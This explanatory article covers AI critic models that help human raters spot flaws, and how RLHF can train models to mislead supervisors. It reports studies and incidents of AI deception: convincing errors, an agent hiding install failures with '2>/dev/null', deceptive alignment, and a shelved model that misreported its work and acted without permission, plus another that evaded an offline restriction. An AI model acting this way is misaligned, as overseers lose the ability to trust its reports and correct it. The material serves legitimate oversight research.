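# Training AI assistants to show human supervisors what they miss, and the risk that supervised models hide information

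## What problem are assistance models meant to solve?

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT train them partly on human judgement. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more common. But the raters overlook mistakes, and the mistakes get harder to spot as the models improve. An assistance model is a second AI model that developers train to help the supervisor, who is the person (or, in some experiments, the weaker model standing in for a person) judging the answers. The supervised model gives those answers and learns from the supervisor's judgements. One kind of assistance model, the critic, writes critiques, which describe specific flaws in an answer in ordinary language.

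### How human ratings become a training signal

The usual method of training on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where people compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to GPT-3, then OpenAI's large language model, with a team of 40 contractors.

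1. Contractors write good responses to a set of prompts (about 13,000), and developers fine-tune the language model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several outputs for each prompt in a larger set (about 33,000), and the contractors rank them.
3. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output the contractors would prefer.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its outputs, on another 31,000 or so prompts, score higher with the reward model.

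Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The reward model gives each output a number, r. In the version of Christiano and colleagues, the predicted probability that a person prefers output A to output B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

and training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Nothing in the formula refers to whether A is correct. Suppose that A is right but clumsy, that B reads smoothly and contains an error the raters cannot see, and that they pick B four times out of five. The best fit then puts B's score above A's by the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4, and step 4 pushes the supervised model towards outputs like B.

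Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless raters by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Such errors average out as comparisons accumulate. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) points out a worse problem, which is that raters can miss flaws systematically. When nearly every rater misses the same flaw, the comparisons are all skewed in the same direction, so more data only reinforces the error in the reward model. No person rates the outputs in step 4, so the reward model then applies that error to text nobody has read. Developers can collect new ratings, but the same raters will miss the same flaws.

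Some of ChatGPT's training data contained false positives, meaning flawed outputs that the supervisor had approved. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic trained at OpenAI and run on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Reviewers re-examined the answers CriticGPT flagged, with its critiques in front of them, and in 24% of cases agreed on a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had already flagged. For the same reason, the 24% is not an estimate of how many "flawless" answers were bad.

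### The proposal of 2022

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, though the term's meaning has changed. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues were concerned with how to make effective use of limited human oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. More raters would ease a shortage of oversight but would do little for a task that none of them can judge.

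Three papers from 2018 had already suggested using AI to help people judge AI. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier subproblems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that models argue for and against an answer in front of a human judge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) described recursive reward modelling, in which agents that people have already trained with a reward model help them evaluate the next agent.

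OpenAI put the idea more simply in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (June 2022), which reported that the critiques had helped people find flaws in summaries. The announcement set out a plan for assistants that point out flaws, help people understand what is going on and answer their questions. OpenAI thought this help mattered most with models that might try to mislead their supervisors or hide information. For those, it wanted to "train equally smart assistance models to point out what humans don't notice".

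Critiques take longer to read than a verdict of "flawed" or "not flawed", but they may reveal flaws that people miss. A discriminator, the kind of model that gives such verdicts, learns from human labels and so inherits human blind spots. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. Human labels for "this code is vulnerable" would all be wrong about it, and a discriminator trained on them would pass the code. A critic might still describe the vulnerability, because it is trained on human judgements of whether a flaw is real once it has been described.

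Two years later OpenAI said it was starting to build models like CriticGPT into its own rating process. It is unclear how far OpenAI or any other company has gone with this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Confirming a flaw and finding one

The proposal depends on flaws being easier to confirm, once pointed out, than to find. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced CriticGPT, gives a short Python function as an example. The function was supposed to open a file at a given path and refuse access to anything outside `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code converts the path to its absolute form and uses `startswith()` to check that it begins with `/safedir`. This looks right because `/safedir/report.txt` passes and `/etc/passwd`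 does not.

CriticGPT's critique was that a user could get round the test with a similarly named directory or a symbolic link. For example, the function would open `/safedir_private/keys.txt` because the path begins with `/safedir`, even though the file is outside the permitted directory. A symbolic link is a file system entry that redirects to another location, so one placed inside `/safedir` can lead anywhere. A supervisor who reads the critique can confirm the problem with the directory name in seconds by comparing two strings. Without the critique, the supervisor would have to think of the ways a path can begin correctly but lead somewhere else. CriticGPT suggested using the function `os.path.commonpath`, which fixes the directory name problem but not the symbolic link problem unless the programmer resolves the links first, so the supervisor has to check the suggested repair too. Searching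 for problems is slow even for experienced people. The contractors of McAleese and colleagues, who reported a median of five years with Python, took a median of around fifty minutes to write a critique of one answer.

Saunders and colleagues support the premise with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. They treat the human as a computer limited to polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and the model as a computer with no such limit. Training covers only the class P, the problems the human could solve alone, if the human has to demonstrate solutions, but it extends to NP and co-NP if the human only has to check them. In NP, a "yes" answer comes with a proof that the human can check in polynomial time, and in co-NP, a "no" answer does. Most computer scientists believe that NP is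 larger than P.

Adding a critic raises this by one level. The human now accepts an answer if no critique of it holds up, so the problem has the form "there is an answer A such that, for every critique C, the human rejects C". Problems of this form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

| What people provide | What training rewards | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of the task | Imitating a person | 0 |
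| Judgements of answers, as in RLHF | Answers in which people find no flaw | 1 |
| Judgements of critiques, and of answers with a critic's help | Answers in which people find no flaw even with that help | 2 |

A critic of critiques would add a third level, and so on. The analogy assumes that the human never misjudges a critique, that the model always produces the decisive critique if one exists, and that computation is unlimited. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that the original theory of debate let the honest side simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps, and they designed protocols that need only polynomially many.

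Jan Leike, then one of the leads of OpenAI's alignment team, makes the broadest case that judging work is easier than producing it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he cites sport, consumer products, job performance and peer review. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agree on acceptance 77% of the time. This agreement is weaker support here than it looks, because two committees with the same blind spot will also agree.

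Leike himself gives exceptions to the rule that judging work is easier than doing it. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature. The more relevant exception is work built to deceive, which may be much harder to judge than honest work. A malicious system could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and a reviewer unaware of the trick would approve the code. If the reviewer cannot safely run the code, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding what is wrong with it. These cases count against unaided judgement, but a critic could still help if the reviewer can confirm the trick once it is described.

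Saunders and colleagues give a counterexample to their own premise that a reviewer can check a critique. If a model proposes a plan to solve climate change, judging the plan may raise complex economic questions. A critic might object that the plan underestimates what a carbon tax would cost industry. To confirm this, the supervisor needs an economic forecast, which may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change, and those are close to the original question. In a talk the following year, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) said that people would have to break evaluation into parts that do not depend on one another in a circle, though he did not claim that every task allows this.

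Some flaws may also be hard to put into words. A model might correctly predict that a drug is dangerous but have no explanation that a person could follow. In the earlier essay, Leike answers that an assistant can at least point out the lack of evidence, and the supervisor can then reject the output. This protects the supervisor, but it also means rejecting good work when people cannot assess the evidence for it.

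### Why the assistant should know as much as the supervised model

An assistant can't point out a flaw it doesn't recognise, even if the supervisor could easily confirm it. This is why the assistant is meant to be "equally smart". A much weaker assistant could miss the same mistakes as the supervisor, while a much stronger one would itself be difficult to supervise.

Saunders and colleagues trained a single model both to write summaries and to criticise them, so that the two roles would not differ in ability. They expected that any mistake the model "knows about" when it answers would also be "known" when it writes a critique. This covers only mistakes that the supervised model has the information to recognise. If it lacks that information, an assistant with the same knowledge lacks it too, and both can be wrong about the same fact without any sign of the error.

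Equal ability also doesn't guarantee shared knowledge. Two separately trained models can do equally well on a test but fail different questions, so a critic that matches the supervised model's average score may still lack the information it needs for a particular critique. Using one model for both jobs avoids this problem, but doesn't guarantee that the model will put what it has learned into a critique. Saunders and colleagues say explicitly that a model that "knows" of a flaw but cannot explain it to a person is not an effective assistant.

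## How could training lead a model to mislead its supervisors or hide information?

The raters in the previous section overlooked flaws that were already in the answers. Training on their ratings can also make flaws harder to see, in three possible ways. Training makes convincing errors more common because they earn better ratings than obvious ones. A supervisor who sees only part of a model's work rewards the model for making that part look good. And a model with an aim its supervisors would object to could deliberately hide information from them.

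The first two can happen without any intention to deceive. The main experiment on the first is disputed. Researchers have proved that the second occurs in simple mathematical models. The evidence for the third comes mostly from developers' brief accounts of their own models.

### Selection for convincing errors

Suppose that half of a model's errors are obvious and half are plausible. Supervisors approve 10% of the obvious errors and 60% of the plausible ones, so they approve 35% of the model's wrong answers. If training shifts the mix to 10% obvious and 90% plausible, they approve 55%, even though the model is wrong just as often and they judge each kind of error as they did before.

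In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training can lead a model to mislead people. Earlier researchers had mostly produced misleading models on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive people or by training it on malicious behaviour. Wen, Zhong and colleagues use the term "unintended sophistry" for cases where a model gets better at convincing people that it is right without being right more often, though nobody trained it to mislead.

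The study distinguishes three rewards:

- The true reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not.
- The human reward is 1 if a person with limited time judges the answer correct.
- The training reward is the automatic score that the algorithm maximises, because asking a person about every output would cost too much.

Wen and colleagues expected training to raise both the training reward and the human reward it imitates. The true reward might not change. This is a demanding prediction, because a model can often earn a high automatic score with output that any person would recognise as bad. To mislead people, it has to learn tricks that also work on evaluators who were not involved in its training.

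The experiments used two tasks with known correct answers. In QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) and argued for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, the model wrote a Python program. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, which run a program on a given input and check the output. Each problem had 34 tests on average. Llama 2 answered the questions and DeepSeek-Coder wrote the programs. Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters each.

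For QuALITY, the training reward came from one of two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on judgements from people who evaluated arguments about such passages without a time limit. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they gave a program the full reward if it passed the problem's two simplest unit tests.

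The evaluators were 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering (mostly teachers, writers, editors or students) and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and they earned more for correct judgments. They did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after reinforcement learning. In all three set-ups, they approved more outputs after training, although the share of correct outputs barely changed.

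| Set-up | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| APPS programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed cannot explain the rise. A few gullible evaluators cannot explain it either, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the model was trained. They also did not try less hard, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly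 more tests.

The evaluators' comments and tests help explain what changed. Both versions of the QuALITY model invented evidence, but the later version's inventions were more convincing. In one answer about open-access publishing, it backed the wrong choice with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The later version also contradicted itself less, whereas before training an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other.

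The later programs lacked the mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on writing three to five tests of their own, and wrong programs often passed them all. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The program written for the same problem before training had passed 58.3%, but its clear structure made its error easy to see.

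Wen and colleagues also looked for signs of the effect inside the model with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In earlier research, a probe for detecting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it had scored 99.3% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF. One possible reason is that training made a persuasive style more common without the model representing, on a given question, that its answer was wrong, which would have left the probe with nothing of that kind to detect.

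### Doubts about the experiment

In a control run, Wen and colleagues trained the models on the true reward instead of the flawed one. Correctness rose and the false positive rate went up much less, which supports the view that the flawed reward was the cause. But several features of the main experiment make its figures hard to apply to ordinary RLHF.

The programming reward was based on a few tests rather than human ratings. Wen and colleagues chose it after a pilot in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63), but a program could fail the other thirty or so tests without losing any reward. The result shows what happens when training rewards a shallow check and people then rely on much the same check. A reward model trained on real judgements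 of code might be harder to exploit.

The time limits also matter, because few people could read a 5,000-token passage carefully in three minutes. With more time, the evaluators would probably have caught more errors. But the limits cannot explain everything, because the task-specific reward model had learned from people who had no time limit.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) raise a more serious objection. They reviewed the code and attributed much of the result to "major bugs" that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. After correcting the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support there for the original claim. The control run does not rule out their explanation, because switching to the true reward would remove any weakness caused by bugs along with any caused by human judgement.

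Chandna and colleagues tested only one set-up. They agree with the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, but they object to using this experiment as evidence for it.

Another comparison found no effect, though on a different behaviour. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studies "faking", in which a model responds to a harmful request with an answer that looks compliant but is deliberately wrong. It compares six publicly available models, some trained only to imitate examples and others trained further on preference comparisons. Faking was slightly less common in the second group, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.44), and a comparison of only six models could detect only a large difference.

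The argument from selection still holds despite these objections, because it only requires that raters approve plausible errors more often than obvious ones. But the percentages in the table can't be treated as estimates of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

### When the supervisor sees only part of the work

Wen and colleagues' evaluators could see each output but lacked the time or skill to judge it. Models that act through software tools pose a different problem, because much of their work isn't visible to evaluators. For example, users can rate ChatGPT's answers without seeing the web pages it read. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF rewards in such cases.

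Let s stand for everything that happens in one run of a task, G(s) for its true value to the supervisor, and o for the record that the supervisor sees. Different runs can leave the same record. After seeing o, the supervisor gives each possible run s′ a probability B(s′ | o). The apparent value of the run is the average over those possibilities:

G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

The supervisor then compares records by their apparent value. The reward model is trained as if the supervisor had seen everything, so it learns G_obs instead of G. A policy is a model's way of choosing actions. J is the average true value of a policy's runs, and J_obs is their average apparent value. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF selects a policy with the highest J_obs.

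Two kinds of error separate J from J_obs. A run's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it does not. Its underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. E⁺ and E⁻ are the averages of these errors over a policy's runs. Lang and colleagues use them to define two failures of a policy, relative to some reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: E⁺ is higher and J_obs is higher. The supervisor overestimates the work more, and the policy looks better.
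- Overjustification: E⁻ is lower and J is lower. The supervisor underestimates the work less, but the work is worth less.

Suppose that RLHF selects a policy that is not actually the best, and that the best policy does not look the best. Lang and colleagues prove that, compared with the best policy, the selected one must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, provided that the same events always leave the same record. The theorem also covers direct preference optimisation, a common alternative to RLHF that needs no separate reward model. "Deceptive" here describes the effect on the supervisor, and the proof assumes nothing about the model's intent.

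In one of their examples, an agent setting up a computer has installed the graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, a software platform for running computations on graphics cards. This works half the time. The agent can log any error message or add `2>/dev/null` to the command, which discards error messages. The supervisor reads only the log, and considers a hidden failure one point worse than a logged one. When the log mentions only the drivers, the supervisor thinks the agent is equally likely to have hidden a failure or never tried to install CUDA.

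| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| Attempt failed, error logged | Drivers installed, then an error | −4 | −4 |
| Attempt failed, error hidden | Drivers installed | −5 | −2 |
| No attempt | Drivers installed | 1 | −2 |

The outcomes in the last two rows produce the same log, so the supervisor values each at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. An agent that logs its errors is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and the supervisor estimates this correctly. An agent that hides them is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, but the supervisor estimates 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide its errors, an example of deceptive inflation in which the supervisor overestimates the agent's work by 1.5 points on average.

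With these numbers, suspicion removes the incentive to hide errors only if the supervisor gives a cover-up a probability above 5/6. But that much suspicion can also lead the agent to take bad risks. Suppose the supervisor puts the probability at 90% and the installation now succeeds only one time in ten. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but stopping looks like a cover-up to the supervisor and appears to be worth −4.4. Attempting the installation without hiding errors is worth −2.5, and the supervisor values it correctly. RLHF therefore trains the agent to overjustify its behavior, by attempting an installation that will probably fail just to show that it is hiding nothing.

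An assistance model could remove the incentive to hide errors or strengthen it. Suppose a critic reads the commands as well as the log and reports `2>/dev/null` every time it hides a failure. The supervisor can now tell the last two rows of the table apart. In the first version of the example, hiding errors then appears to be worth its true value of 3, which is less than the 3.5 for logging them, so the model no longer has an incentive to hide them. If the critic doesn't notice the hidden failure or doesn't report it, the supervisor takes the lack of a warning as reassurance, and hiding errors appears to be worth more than it did without a critic.

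Lang and colleagues also tried telling the learning algorithm what the supervisor can see and what they believe. In four small simulated cases with an artificial supervisor, this produced the best policy in three. It failed in the first example above, and more data would not have helped, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was discarding error messages. The supervisor's choices therefore reveal only an average value for the two kinds of success, and the algorithm can wrongly assign a high value to success with the messages switched off. The theory had predicted the same ambiguity in one of the three successful cases, and Lang and colleagues attributed the good result there to luck.

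The mathematics is firmer than the evidence from Wen and colleagues, but it describes simple worlds. The model assumes that the supervisor has definite beliefs about every possible run and doesn't update them to match what the policy does. If the supervisor knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J and neither failure would occur. Nobody knows a large language model's policy exactly, so the failures remain possible in practice, but we can't tell from the theorem how often they happen.

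### Hiding information for the supervisor's benefit

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove that a model can hide information even when its goals have not gone wrong. In their setup, a human and an AI assistant want the same thing, but only the human knows at the outset what that is, and each may see things that the other cannot. An action interferes with observation if another available action would have had the same effects and the same immediate reward but left the human better informed.

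Emmons and colleagues show that the best possible assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human sees, even when the human also plays perfectly, because interference can convey a message. Suppose the assistant knows a software package is broken but cannot say so, and controls only whether the package's manual is visible. If both understand a missing manual to mean "do not install this", hiding the manual withholds some information but conveys something more important.

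The result depends on judging interference one action at a time. Emmons and colleagues prove that when the assistant's policy is judged as a whole, there is always a best solution without interference. They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, though with more uncertainty.

They found two further incentives to interfere, both of which depend on how the human behaves. If the human always chooses the option with the highest immediate reward, the assistant may hide information to learn what the human wants from what they then choose. This incentive disappears if the human can state their preferences directly. The second incentive arises when people make worse choices with full information than with less. The assistant may then leave things out to make the decision easier.

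That last incentive applies to critics, since a supervisor who gets forty critiques may judge worse than one who gets only the three that matter. A critic that leaves some critiques out is therefore not necessarily hiding anything, but the supervisor cannot tell whether it chose well without knowing what it left out.

### Deliberate concealment

A model deliberately conceals information when it has the information but withholds or misstates it because one of the model's aims would suffer if the supervisor knew. That aim could simply be to finish an assigned task, if the supervisor would stop the work after learning how the model was doing it.

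Training could lead a model to mislead its supervisors or hide information because ratings depend on what the model does, not why. Suppose a model has picked up an aim that its supervisors would train out if they noticed it. The model would get lower ratings if it acted on the aim openly, but if it hid the aim, it would be rated as highly as a model without it, so ratings alone couldn't distinguish the two. The extreme case is deceptive alignment, a scenario Lang and colleagues describe as hypothetical, in which a model convinces people that it shares their goals while it plans to take control later. Researchers have deliberately trained hidden aims into models to see whether anyone can find them, but that does not show how often ordinary training produces such aims.

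Developers have reported less dramatic behaviour in their own models. OpenAI's 2024 safety documentation for o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, recorded cases in which the model knowingly gave users false information or left out something important. OpenAI looked for such cases with a basic monitor that read the model's written reasoning. That reasoning is better evidence of intent than a false answer alone, because it may show that the model had the correct information. The evidence is still indirect, since written reasoning may not reflect everything that led to the answer.

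In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and at times failed to report accurately what it had or had not done, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI said the model also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short partly in "how it communicates back to the user" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

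OpenAI had a commercial reason to play these problems down, so its account deserves some weight, but it contains very little detail. Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the original report did not name them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Press accounts give no rates or examples. They also don't show whether the model misreported its work in the same runs in which it overstepped its permission. If it did, that would suggest a cover-up.

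Without such details, the false reports could have come from any of the three routes. If graders reward reports of finished work and seldom compare them with a log of the model's actions, training favours reports that sound complete. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less prone to "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised action. A grader who sees only that the task is finished will reward unauthorised action as well as persistence.

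Rule-breaking and concealment need separate evidence, as an incident from the same month shows. Mint reports that on 20 September a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline, got round a restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Nothing in Mint's account indicates that the model tried to hide what it had done.

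OpenAI plans to look for the root cause of GPT-6.1 Astra's problems and to use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. To reward accurate reports of completed work, the grader must be able to tell them from inaccurate ones. A complete log of the model's actions would make many false claims easy to catch. If the log is incomplete or too long to read, the training could reward reports that only look accurate.

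## Can model-written critiques help people find flaws they would have missed?

Saunders and colleagues first showed in June 2022 that model-written critiques can help people find flaws. People who saw critiques of short summaries found about 50% more flaws, and they were better at finding flaws that someone had hidden on purpose. Later trials on harder material have had weaker and more mixed results. Model-written critiques do identify flaws that people miss, but people who get a model's help often do no better overall than people who work alone.

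### Training a model to write critiques

The task was topic-based summarisation, or summarising one aspect of a text. Contractors wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries for over 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia pages and web articles. One text is about a quiet king who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. A summary of the story's setting describes a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should mention the video game.

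Saunders and colleagues collected the training data in three rounds. After each round they trained a model on everything they had so far.

1. Contractors wrote questions about a text and answered them, and a model learned to answer such questions by imitating them.
2. Contractors wrote critiques of the model's answers and revised the answers to fix the flaws. If a contractor had no critique of an answer, it counted as flawless.
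3. The model wrote between 8 and 16 critiques of each answer, and contractors marked the helpful ones.

For summaries, the final training set contained about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgements of whether a critique was helpful. A single model served as both author and critic so that the two would be equally capable. It learned to write a summary, predict whether people would find a flaw in it, write a critique, score that critique for helpfulness and revise the summary. The helpfulness score mattered because the model had to write a critique even when an answer had no flaws, so some critiques were bound to be bad.

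### The assistance experiment

Contractors read a question and a summary and wrote as many different critiques of the summary as they could. In half the cases they also saw up to eight critiques by the model, with duplicates removed, sorted by helpfulness score. They could copy a critique into their own list with one click and then edit it. There was no time limit. The researchers chose longer texts than those used in training because they expected assistance to make more difference on longer texts.

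For each question there were three summaries:

- The model that wrote the critiques wrote one summary.
- A contractor wrote an honest summary.
- The same contractor wrote a misleading summary with a planted flaw, meaning a flaw inserted on purpose so that the experimenters know what a critic ought to find. The flaw had to be serious but hard to spot, such as a missing detail or a contradiction of something the text only implies.

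Each summary went to one contractor with critiques and another without, and none of them had seen the text before.

| Measure | No critiques shown | Eight critiques shown |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which people found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
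| Share of critiques of misleading summaries judged valid | 73% | 71% |

Assisted contractors found more flaws in all three kinds of summary and spent only slightly longer on each summary. They copied most of their critiques from the model and edited only 15% of those. The number they copied was about the same as the total that unassisted contractors wrote. Since assisted contractors reported about 50% more critiques overall, they must have written only about half as many themselves as unassisted contractors did. That isn't necessarily a loss, because the model's critiques may already have covered flaws they would have found on their own.

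In an earlier trial that varied the number of critiques, contractors found 0.74 flaws per summary with no critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight, so the second four helped almost as much as the first four. They took 6.3 minutes with none, 5.8 with four and 6.3 with eight.

### Checking that the extra flaws were real

People may have reported more flaws because they accepted whatever critiques they saw. If so, a model that writes plausible but wrong critiques would also make them report more flaws and give lower ratings. For an ordinary summary, the experimenters had no independent way to tell a good critique of a bad summary from a misleading critique of a good one.

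The misleading summaries avoided this problem because each writer knew the planted flaw and had recorded it in advance. The writers later checked whether the other contractors had found the flaw and judged whether each of those contractors' critiques was valid.

Assisted contractors found 45% of the planted flaws and unassisted contractors found 27%, each with a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the two groups are independent, the difference is about two and a half times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The share of critiques that were valid hardly changed, which suggests that assisted contractors didn't find more flaws merely by being less careful about what they accepted.

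Judging by the figures in the table, invalid critiques also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, roughly in line with the valid ones, so someone who uses the critiques to judge a summary gets more false objections as well as more true ones. The writers' judgements of validity are also less reliable evidence than the planted flaws, because a writer could misjudge a critique of another part of the summary.

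### Larger models as critics

A critic has to improve as the model it criticises improves. Saunders and colleagues compared five models of different ability, each criticising its own summaries. The share of summaries in which contractors found no flaw was under 15% for the weakest model and over 30% for the best. Among summaries in which people had found a flaw, those by larger models were still harder to criticise.

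But the larger models were also better critics, and their critiques improved faster than their summaries became harder to critique. The best model's critiques of its own summaries were helpful more often than a small model's critiques of its own, even though the small model's summaries were much easier to critique. The best model's critiques were still helpful much less often than critiques written by people.

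The trend was less clear on four artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers or putting words in alphabetical order, where a program could check both the answer and the critique. Saunders and colleagues said they had no strong reason to think critics would always improve faster. They also didn't know whether the trend would hold for a model trained with reinforcement learning both to answer and to criticise. This gap matters because reinforcement learning may favour convincing errors.

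### Limits of the 2022 experiment

The task was easy. OpenAI estimated that a person needs only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, whereas the proposal is meant for work that people cannot reliably judge at all. The experiment may understate how much critics can help, because an easy task leaves less room for improvement. It may also overstate it, because people can check a critique of a summary against the text, and harder tasks may not offer such an easy way to check.

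Most of the additional flaws were minor, and the most common complaint was that a summary had left something out. Assistance also increased the number of inaccuracies and serious flaws that contractors reported, but by less. Whether an omission is important is partly a matter of opinion. When Saunders and colleagues asked contractors which of two critiques was more helpful, the contractors agreed with one another only about 75% of the time. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) addresses the lack of an objective standard by collecting flawed solutions in which experts have confirmed each error. Researchers can use the collection to test critics on harder problems.

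The model learned only by imitation, so it was unlikely to produce a critique that no contractor would have written. It could remind people of things they would have noticed with more care, but the experiment doesn't show that it could point out something beyond their understanding. The model could sometimes tell that a summary was flawed without writing a useful critique of it. People wrote the deliberately misleading summaries, so the experiment didn't test a critic against a model that had learned to hide its mistakes.

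Saunders and colleagues had first tried a task closer to ordinary RLHF, in which contractors chose the better of two answers. They took the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the correct choice and tested whether critiques made one person more likely to agree with it. Human-written critiques did, by a statistically significant amount. Model-written critiques made people faster, but the gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance, and the researchers dropped the task because it needed too much labour. The successful experiment therefore shows that critiques helped people list flaws, but not that they improved the comparisons used to train a reward model.

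### Trials on harder tasks

AI critics can find flaws that people overlook in difficult work. McAleese and colleagues found that critics caught more inserted bugs than human contractors did. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One scientist called an AI reviewer's objection "a good point that was missed by the human reviewers", and another said an AI reviewer had raised a major issue that the human reviewers missed. These remarks show that AI reviewers sometimes catch what human reviewers miss, but not how often.

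It is harder to show that a critic improves the work of the person it assists. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024) had 29 experienced developers review small programs containing 48 planted flaws. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a review by GPT-4, and some from a list of every planted flaw, which the developers believed an AI had written.

With GPT-4's help, developers reported an average of 11.8 issues per program, against 7.7 without it. But the median share of planted flaws they found was 50% in both cases. The extra issues were mostly minor. Two other developers rated the severity of GPT-4's additional points at 1.6 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.2 for the planted flaws. GPT-4 missed, for example, a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16. Using GPT-4 also didn't save time, because developers had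 to check each comment against the code.

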